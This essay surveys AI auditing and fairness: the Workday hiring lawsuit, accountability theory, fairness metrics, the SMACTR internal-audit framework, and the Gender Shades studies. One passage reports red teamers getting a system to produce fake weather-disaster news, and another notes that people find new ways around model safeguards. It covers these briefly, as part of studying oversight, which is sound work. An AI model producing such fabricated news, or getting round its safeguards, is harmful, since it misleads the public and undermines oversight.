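# Auditing deployed AI systems and judging their fairness in context

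## What it means to hold an AI developer answerable

AI auditing means checking an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, so that others can hold somebody to those expectations. Employers, banks, courts and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. The developers of those systems can answer for them in a few ways. Their own employees or outsiders can test a system, or the company can publish documentation (standard written records of the data, the model and its known weaknesses). Each of these methods needs a standard to judge by, and fairness between groups of people is one of the most disputed standards.

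Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a finance degree and years of experience in IT and customer service, is suing Workday, a company that sells personnel software to employers. According to the allegations Judge Rita Lin (2024) set out in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 positions at companies that screen applicants with Workday's tools, and was rejected every time. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he already held there on contract. Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, says the software discriminates by race, age and disability, but no court has yet found that it does.

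It is unclear whether Unum or Workday owes the applicant an answer. Unum was filling the job, but it may not know how the software reached a recommendation, if it made one. Workday supplied the software, but it told the court in November 2026 that it "made none of the decisions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A Workday spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

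Lin had already tested that position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor sells a screening tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the vendor knows this but its customers do not. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that, unless the vendor itself can be liable, it seems nobody would be. In July 2024 she let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may be the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, in this case rejecting candidates. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she found that Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to discriminate.

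The court has since let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. The court's decision is little indication of the claim's merits, because Mobley only had to clear a "low bar" to get it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday wants the group broken up, and Lin will hear the argument on 9 March 2027.

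### The actor and the forum

Much of the writing on accountability for AI borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration concerned with the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens argued that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions and proposed a narrow meaning. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

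The actor is first obliged, formally or informally, to give information about what it did and why. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Next it reaches a judgement, which may well be favourable. The last step is consequences, which range from fines and civil remedies to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still get a complainant redress, and an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

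Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. His position seems more useful for AI, where a company can publish a great deal about a product and still be free to ignore every question about it. He also does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing information provides material for a forum but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

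Mobley's rejections did not complete the first step because they came without reasons. He had to find a forum, the federal court, that could make Workday hand over information and argue its case. More than three years into the suit, the court has not yet judged whether anyone discriminated.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Andrew Kun, 2025) applies the same steps to AI and adds a final step, changing the system. For Kun, the purpose is to steer what happens next, and punishment is only a tool for that. The forum questions a responsible party, such as the developer, which is sensible because software can't be fined.

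### Four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she wrote with three co-authors, returns to her argument and explains that it started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame. On that account, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Nissenbaum named four barriers, each of which hides or breaks some part of this connection between a person and a harm.

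When many people contribute to an AI system, it is hard to trace the cause of a harm, a problem known as *many hands*. One group collects the data, another picks the type of model, a third trains and tests it, and a customer deploys it. The system is often built on another company's general-purpose model. Workday's defence is close to a textbook case. The company says that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Even if all of that is true, an applicant may have nobody to ask.

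*Bugs* can make negligence look like bad luck when everyone accepts that software has errors. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible than it was in 1996, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe each missed cancer as one of the errors they predicted. If accuracy then drops in real clinics, they may call that a bug too, even when the cause is careless work or patients unlike those in the training data. An error that was once unavoidable can also become a sign of sloppiness as debugging tools improve.

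Treating *the computer as scapegoat* hides the person behind it, and people do this because the machine has taken the place of a responsible human. Nissenbaum compares the machine to a bullet, which also plays a causal part in a shooting, though nobody blames it. Lin made a similar point when she wrote that accepting Workday's argument would let companies escape liability by saying they had handed hiring to someone else or to artificial intelligence.

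*Ownership without liability* means that a company can be to blame for what its product does without having to answer for it. Software companies keep their rights in a product, but their terms of service, which the user accepts with a click, disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies make and sell software and to the mystique around it, not to the nature of software itself. They regard tracing harm through the many people involved as a solvable technical problem. Audits are one attempt to solve it.

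### What an audit is, and who carries it out

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, follow Abeba Birhane and colleagues in defining an audit as an independent assessment of a particular target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its open or tacit aim. That aim separates an audit from an ordinary test, so an engineer who measures a model's accuracy out of curiosity has not audited it. Read strictly, "independent" would mean that no company could audit itself, but most writers use the word more loosely. For Jin and colleagues, audits include the tests that forensic laboratories run on software they are about to use.

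Researchers tested landlords and employers for discrimination long before they tested software. They send two testers who match closely in everything relevant but differ in one trait, such as ethnicity, and record how each one fares. A single pair proves little, because the landlord may have been in a bad mood, but a pattern over hundreds of pairs is much harder to explain away. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing algorithms in the same way. Kun describes their designs, which ranged from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with a system and recording what it did. Software is in one way easier to test than a landlord, because a tester with permission can send it thousands of almost identical applications. As with landlords, though, the test reveals a difference in treatment without showing what caused it.

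Audits can also be sorted by who does them and who pays. In a first-party, or internal, audit, employees of the developer or of the organisation using the system examine it. In a second-party audit, the company hires an outsider. In a third-party audit, an outsider such as a regulator, university group or newspaper works without the company's money. The term "external audit" covers both second-party and third-party audits.

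Papers on AI auditing label auditors inconsistently, so readers need to check how each one defines its terms. A consultancy that Workday pays to test its software is an "external" auditor in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which keeps "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. It is an "internal" auditor in *AI auditing* (2024), which applies that label to any auditor with a contract with the audited company. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) would call it a third party, and uses "second-party" for, among others, a colleague from a different team. Many laws also use "third-party" for an auditor the company pays. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes the inconsistency, and adds that people do not conventionally regard investigations by journalists and academics as audits.

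The dispute over terms matters because the auditors a company pays tend to be the ones with access to its systems. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which sets out a five-stage internal audit, says that employees can reach processes and records that outsiders cannot, while an outsider may have only the model's outputs. But companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public does not find such audits credible. Workday, for example, says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but this is a claim about a first-party audit, which Mobley cannot check without a lawsuit.

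### What the auditor looks at

An auditor can examine a model, a deployed system or an organisation. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, and someone auditing the model would feed it résumés and study the results. The deployed system also includes the employer's settings, the screen on which a recruiter sees the result, and what the recruiter does with it, which might be to reject everyone below a cutoff or to ignore the score. Someone auditing the organisation would examine what Workday or the employer tests, what it records, who handles complaints and who can stop a release.

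An audit's result can depend on which part of a system is tested. Jin and colleagues studied software that American forensic laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a crime scene sample. Its output depends heavily on the analyst, who has to estimate how many people's DNA the sample contains. Under the professional standard for auditing this software, audits are meant to test the whole system, including the analyst. Jin and colleagues read five audit reports and found that the laboratories had mostly measured the narrow performance of the software, though all five reports could be interpreted as complying with the standard. Five reports are a small sample, but they show that an audit can satisfy the wording of a standard and miss the part of the system where errors may enter.

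### The arithmetic of fairness

A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's outputs or errors between groups of people. One invented example covers the few that matter here. A screening tool advances or rejects 100 applicants from each of two groups. We assume, generously, that somebody knows which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, advanced | 45 | 18 |
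| Qualified, rejected | 5 | 2 |
| Unqualified, advanced | 15 | 24 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 35 | 56 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the tool advances. For group A it is (45 + 15) / 100, or 60%, and for group B it is (18 + 24) / 100, or 42%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for group B it is 42 / 60, or 0.70. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

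The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified people whom the tool advances. It is 30% in both groups (15 of 50 in group A and 24 of 80 in group B). The *false negative rate* is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects. It is 10% in both groups (5 of 50 in group A and 2 of 20 in group B). *Precision* is the share of advanced people who are qualified. It is 75% in group A (45 of 60) but about 43% in group B (18 of 42).

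So the same tool has equal error rates for the two groups but unequal selection rates and precision, and whether it is fair depends on which measure one chooses. Such conflicts are often unavoidable. Which error does harm also depends on the use. A false negative harms a job applicant, while a false positive harms someone wrongly flagged for benefit fraud.

The measures also need different data. An impact ratio requires only outcomes and group membership, but even those can be missing. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Error rates and precision require knowing who was qualified. Employers never see how the people they rejected would have done, so in hiring, the table's column for who was qualified usually records somebody's judgement, which may be biased.

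### Two disputes

Holding a developer answerable is harder when the system does more than produce scores. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many actions, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little human direction. A recruiting agent might search for candidates, write to them, rank the replies and book interviews, whereas a screening model only produces the ranking.

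For both simple scoring tools and agents, people disagree about who should examine the system. Some trust the developer's own staff, who can see the most, while others trust outsiders, who have less reason to be lenient. Still others focus on documentation that anyone can read and challenge. People also disagree about what should be judged for fairness. Some would judge only the model, which an auditor can measure with numbers like those above. Others would judge the model together with the employer, the recruiter and the rules around them, in which case a description of only the software's inputs and outputs leaves out part of what needs judging.

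## The case for audits by the company itself

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and seven colleagues, makes a detailed case for internal audits. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google.

Their first argument is that outsiders usually examine a system after its launch, when it may already have harmed people. Outsiders also see little of the system, because companies treat the training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. An employee can look at both and question the engineers while the product is unfinished. If the risks outweigh the benefits, the company can drop the product before anyone has used it. For instance, before any employer bought a hiring tool, the vendor's staff could check whether it rejects graduates of historically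 Black colleges, the case Judge Lin imagined.

Ordinary quality control would probably miss a fault like that. Raji and colleagues compare such a system to a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. They wanted a separate check against a different standard. No formal standard for AI ethics existed, so they proposed using the company's own published AI principles. They knew that at least 63 initiatives had issued such principles and that critics found them vague. They also accepted that an audit would delay development. In their view, it has to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is the opposite of how AI companies like to work.

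### Methods from older industries

Commercial aviation has about one accident for every two million flights, a record that took manufacturers, airlines and regulators decades to achieve. Raji and colleagues borrowed several of its practices. One is the checklist, preferably with open questions, because engineers can tick a yes/no box without thinking. Another is traceability, the ability to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. They also borrowed Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each, then decide what to do about the worst failures. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet applied FMEA to the ethical risks of AI products.

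Makers of medical devices must state what a device is for, and the intended use determines how strict the controls are. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. The same reasoning applies to software, since an algorithm that sorts pictures of cats needs less scrutiny than one that looks for tumours, even if the code is identical. American device makers must also keep a *design history file*, a record of how they designed, tested and changed the product.

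In the 1950s, financial auditors worked "around the computer", checking accounts by hand even after companies had automated them. A fraud scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. Internal auditors in finance can typically see any record and talk to anyone they need to, and the case for internal AI audits depends on auditors having this kind of access.

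The comparison has limits, and the authors discuss some of them. Aircraft and device makers work from written requirements, while AI teams change their products quickly and often write little down. Changing one source of data can also alter a model's behaviour everywhere, so it's hard to fix one fault in isolation. The older industries also have outside regulators, so it's hard to say how much of their safety record the internal audits explain.

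### The five stages of SMACTR

The framework is called SMACTR, for Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is a document that the process requires. The paper illustrates the framework with an invented consultancy, Company X, which has adopted principles on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Its two clients are also invented. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take a picture when a customer smiles. The audit findings below are therefore imagined too, and they don't show that the method works on a real product.

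**Scoping.** The product team gives the auditors a statement of its principles and a document listing the product's requirements. The auditors then write an ethical review, covering whom the product may affect and whether its use fits the principles, and a social impact assessment of how severe the harm could be. They hardly touch the software at this point. Developers may not notice their own assumptions, so the review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. The auditors use the review and the assessment to decide where to look for harm. The worst outcome for the booth seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer, while a mistake by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

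**Mapping.** The auditors draw one map of the people involved and another of the development process, interview the engineers, and read whatever records exist. The map of people partly addresses the problem of many hands, because it records who contributed to the product and whom to ask later. The interviews matter because each engineer's choice can be sensible by itself and still cause trouble when combined with the others.

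The auditors also begin the FMEA, using what designers, engineers and managers know about existing problems. One row for the photo booth might look like this, with invented ratings.

| What the model should do | How it could fail | Possible cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the camera when a customer smiles | It misses an autistic customer's smile | Too few such expressions in the training data | The customer gets no photo | Low | High | Train on more varied faces |

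Auditors use the ratings to decide what to test first. In many industries, engineers score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Raji and colleagues use a scale of high, mid and low, based on severity and likelihood alone. The missed smile would probably be rated mid.

The screening tool's FMEA would list at least two serious failures. A false positive adds to the load on overworked staff and may separate a family that could have recovered. A false negative may leave a child in danger. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. The authors say that choosing between them is a question of values, which nobody can answer without stating whose values they are using.

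**Artifact Collection.** The auditors write a checklist of the documents the product team should have produced, and the audit review can't begin until they have them all. The list includes a datasheet describing the training data and a model card describing the trained model. If documents are missing, the auditors can make the team write them or write them themselves. According to the booth's datasheet, the photographs are fairly balanced by gender, but about 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger, and skin colours are very unevenly represented. Its model card includes a warning that somebody might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The authors don't fill in these documents for the screening tool. In its datasheet, the team would presumably have to explain where the records of past families came from and who decided that a case counted as abuse, which are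 much harder questions.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the product fail, starting with the failures that the FMEA ranked highest. They show the smile detector pictures designed to confuse it, and in the paper's example it performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which breaches the fairness principle. They give the screening tool a range of family profiles and vary the details that correlate with race or social class, to see whether its assessments change. They record the results in a risk chart, which combines how often each failure occurred with how much damage it would do. Both products have a privacy problem, because the screening tool handles data about children and the smile detector handles faces.

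**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and work with the engineers to write a plan for reducing the risks. They also assemble a design history file and condense it into a summary report. The company's leaders use the plan to decide whether to release the product. Happy-Go-Lucky could retrain its model on more varied faces, ask customers for on-screen permission before the camera works automatically, and explain how it stores photographs. Company X could then approve the booth. It might suspend or cancel the screening tool, because better training data would not settle whether anyone should build it.

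So the same questions lead to a list of repairs for one client and possibly a refusal for the other. But the framework doesn't set a passing standard, so if a model works better for one group than another, the engineers will ask how large a gap is acceptable. Raji and colleagues hope that ethics will develop thresholds like the ones safety engineers set for tolerable risk. Until then, management has to decide how large a gap to accept.

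### Who employs the auditor

The main objection is that Company X wrote the principles, pays the auditors and decides whether anyone outside will read the summary report. It could choose principles that are easy to meet, and it could keep a failed audit secret. Raji and colleagues concede much of this. They write that internal auditors necessarily share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management.

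*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) lists the pressures internal auditors share with their employer, such as keeping costs down and releasing products. It also grants that a company is best placed to understand its own systems, provided nobody inside it blocks the auditors' access. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) takes a similar view of government agencies that use AI, and calls internal audit "necessary but not sufficient". One reason it gives is that even honest auditors may have the same blind spots as the teams they review.

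Bovens counted a superior as a possible forum, so an internal audit can make engineers answer to their managers. It doesn't make the company answer to anyone outside it, and a rejected job applicant has no part in the audit.

Two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left Google within fourteen months of its publication, and both departures are in dispute. They had led the company's ethical AI team together. In 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that she and several colleagues had submitted to a conference. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a copy and reported that it described the risks of large language models.

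Gebru says that Google fired her after she emailed an internal list for women and their allies, accusing the company of claiming to support diversity without acting on it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted, according to Fortune (2020). The Next Web reported that Dean said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions. Dean also complained that she had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the company's review takes two weeks, AI News (2021) reported. Information Age quoted Gebru as replying, "I hadn't resigned". She said that she had asked for conditions and had promised to reply after her holiday. Protesting employees said that Google's internal review had at first approved the paper. More than 1,400 staff signed a letter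 of protest.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google cut off Mitchell's access to its corporate network, according to a post by Gebru quoted in Fortune (2021). It dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell replied that "most of that is news to me", according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* reported that Google had by then put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI work, and that it told employees it would change its policies on diversity and research.

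Both sides agree that Google reviewed its researchers' work and asked for the withdrawal of a paper about a technology it was developing. An auditor employed by the company works under the same conditions. However, the paper was academic research rather than an audit, and the evidence doesn't settle why either woman had to leave.

### What an internal audit gives to outsiders

Supporters of internal audits reply that they intend them as one part of a larger system of checks. Raji and colleagues take this view, and argue that the audits produce records outside auditors can use. A design history file would let an outsider reconstruct who made each decision and what they knew at the time. This seems to me the best argument for internal audits, and Mobley's lawsuit illustrates it.

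 A court can order a company to hand over its test results, but only if somebody ran the tests and kept them.

The reply works only if someone outside the company can demand the file, and SMACTR gives no one that power. A company that expects its records to be used in court may also write less down.

Companies could make their auditors more independent. In business, "internal audit" usually has a narrower meaning than it does in SMACTR: a department that reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply this arrangement to developers of the most advanced AI, focusing on catastrophic risks. Such a department could audit the model, the security and monitoring around it, or the company's decision-making, including who can stop a release. Auditing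 the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Decision-making changes more slowly and costs less to audit. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an employee head the department and bring in outside specialists. The specialists add credibility, and the company can limit how much secret material each of them sees.

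Few leading developers have promised anything of the kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies that twelve companies had published on managing catastrophic risks. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Its policy mentions independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a zero may still have an audit department, and may well have a large team testing its models. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which is more damaging than the internal audit scores to the idea that internal and external audits support each other.

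### How internal teams work in practice

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, published up to August 2025, and finds that responsible AI work has become more professional. Five of the nine people who wrote it work at Microsoft. In early studies, developers discovered bias by accident or discussed it informally, and many had never tested for fairness. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and internal audits, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

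The same review found that more than 120 of the studies reported a lack of expertise, and more than 120 reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff and have to fit their tests into schedules set by the people building the product, so they often check for bias only superficially. Some practitioners run every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the numbers mean, then pick some to defend the model. Others fear that their reviews are becoming a formality. Most of this evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so it is better evidence about working conditions than about whether internal audits prevent harm.

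SMACTR depends on auditors starting early, which often doesn't happen. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do or study red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output. Some worked for technology companies, and others were contractors or academics. They often tested just before release, too late to affect the design, and rarely drew on research about real users. One employee of a social media company was on a team of four that watched for an assigned list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it.

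A contractor in the same study said their team had got a system to generate fake news of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches. The managers first thought the material might work as a social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said, meaning the people who defend the system. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of pressure that critics of internal audits expect.

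More often, the pressure leads to compromise. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts on fairness from universities and companies. The experts described competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the constant need to win colleagues over. As a result, they settled for good-enough evaluations instead of the ones they wanted to run. The lack of access is a problem for the case made in 2020, which assumed that employees could see what they needed.

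Auditors also rely on engineers to supply many of the documents. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI) is a study of governance and project teams at one technology organisation. The researchers sat in on eleven meetings and four working sessions and interviewed five people. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audit processes, but found that the bigger problem was practitioners' resistance to using them.

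*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives one reason for such resistance. Jarvers studied a start-up where he was the AI governance officer and about ten people worked in development and related roles. He and a co-facilitator from outside ran a workshop in which the developers worked through 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. The developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and already met some of them. Requirements meant to let somebody verify their work seemed to them like box-ticking. The company's products were not in the Act's high-risk category, so the developers had little to lose by neglecting these requirements. Still, an outside auditor would need an internal audit to provide records that let somebody else verify the work.

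## The case for audits by outsiders

The strongest reason for outside audits is that people whom a company neither employs nor pays can publish their findings even when the company would rather keep them quiet. A company that audits itself decides who sees the results, and auditors who depend on a company mostly don't publish theirs. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Raji and co-authors Joy Buolamwini and Sasha Costanza-Chock surveyed 152 people who audit AI systems or do related work. They asked 43 auditors for a link to their audits. Seven sent some documentation and only four sent results. Several of the others said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing.

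This silence matters because publicity seems to get faults fixed. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that never happened, and 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. Most respondents were researchers or advocates, who probably favour outside scrutiny. But an internal audit lead at a technology company, who has less reason to favour it, said the best way to get a problem fixed was "to have the press report on it".

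### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Identifying who someone is, as police software does, is a different task. Buolamwini was at MIT and Gebru was at Microsoft Research. Microsoft made one of the three products, so Gebru wasn't an outsider to all of them.

Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two collections of photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis software. About 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin, so a product could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still score well. They therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women and, between them, a wide range of skin colours, and their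 websites published the portraits under licences that allow reuse.

Three people labelled the portraits. A dermatologist then decided the skin type of each person pictured on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They judged sex from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products did. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set, darker-skinned men 25%, lighter-skinned women 23% and lighter-skinned men 30%.

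In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
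| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company could truthfully have advertised the bottom row as 88% to 94% accuracy, even though darker-skinned women accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Looking at skin colour or sex alone would also have misled people, because Face++ did worse on darker skin overall but hardly ever misclassified darker-skinned men.

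Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. The researchers checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, so they concluded that photo quality could not fully explain the gap.

Sceptics of outside audits say that outsiders arrive late and see little, and both were true here. The products were already on sale, and the researchers had only black-box access, meaning they could submit photographs and see the answers. They suspected that the training data contained too few faces like those the products got wrong, but none of the companies described its training data, so they couldn't check this as an employee could have. Still, none of the three companies' documentation gave results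 on any existing test set, so if anyone inside had measured the gap, customers didn't hear about it.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose that outsiders also start earlier, examining a system throughout its development and interviewing everyone from its managers to the people it affects. The researchers tried this on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, with encouraging but early results. However, they count anyone outside the team that built the system as a third party, so a third party could work for the same organization.

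### The re-audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products and added two that the first study had not covered, from Amazon and Kairos. Within seven months of the first study, all three companies it named had released new versions. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower, which put all three at or below about 17%. Their overall error rates were 5.72 to 8.3 points lower. Amazon's product had an error rate of 31.37% for darker-skinned women and 8.66% overall, and Kairos's had rates of 22.50% and 6.60%.

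Being named may explain the difference between the two sets of companies, and some of the evidence supports this. The named companies improved quickly, and most of all on the group that the first study had singled out. Amazon and Kairos were also in roughly the range where the named companies had started.

But the comparison covered only five companies, and nobody chose at random which ones to name. The first study didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ may already have been planning updates. They could also have downloaded the test portraits, which the researchers had released, so their products may have improved less on other faces. Publicity probably sped up the repairs, but we can't tell from the comparison by how much.

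These figures are out of date and don't measure the accuracy of products on sale in 2026. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that predicted people's gender. According to *Outsider Oversight*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began comparing demographic groups in its regular tests of face recognition only in 2019, after Gender Shades. It had therefore missed for years that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

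### What outsiders would need

Most audits need more than a set of portraits and a product anyone can use. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and three colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford compared 13 audit systems from other fields, including nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. All of them let auditors see some confidential information. Outside auditors of AI usually lack such access, and some have faced legal threats for investigating without it. New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist letter, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups investigating it.

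American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Many audits collect data automatically, which can break a website's terms of service, and companies could argue that this is a crime. In a case brought by the audit researcher Christian Sandvig, a federal court ruled that research into discrimination does not violate the act, but a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said the threat still "constantly hangs as a specter" over such work. Raji and her colleagues suggest tying legal protection to professional standards. Auditors who followed the standards would have limited liability, and those who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose their credentials.

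Auditors also have to know where to look. *Outsider Oversight* recommends a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for side effects of drugs. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, which is some evidence that complaints are useful. However, people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods report problems such as bad streets less often, so auditors who relied on complaints might overlook problems there. Job applicants also can't complain about software they don't know about. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked a legal duty to tell people about automated decisions second, behind mandatory audits and ahead of incident reporting.

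Accreditation is more controversial. Its supporters point out that inspectors can be inconsistent. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Based on this evidence, *Outsider Oversight* favours accreditation by a professional body. It is less supportive of government licences, because most studies of licensing for accountants and dentists found that stricter rules did not improve quality.

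Yet 75 survey respondents ranked accreditation last among 13 possible regulations. Accreditation could become a rubber stamp, and it could shut out journalists and community groups. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the EU's audit system needs researchers and civil society groups. A sensible compromise might be to require accreditation for access to confidential material but let anyone test a public product.

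Accredited auditors would still need a standard to audit against. Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and tools. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company called Parity, feared that without a definition, disingenuous firms would rush to sell audits. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit consultancy ORCAA, worried that any definition would be too narrow.

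Raji and her colleagues recommend replacing broad questions such as "Is there bias?" with narrower ones that an auditor can test, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. This helps only where a law already sets the standard, and evidence from accounting suggests that very detailed rules encourage box-ticking.

They also want a register of audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted readers, so that companies could not hide bad results. Audits should also be repeated. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and only further audits revealed that it hadn't.

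### Who pays the auditor

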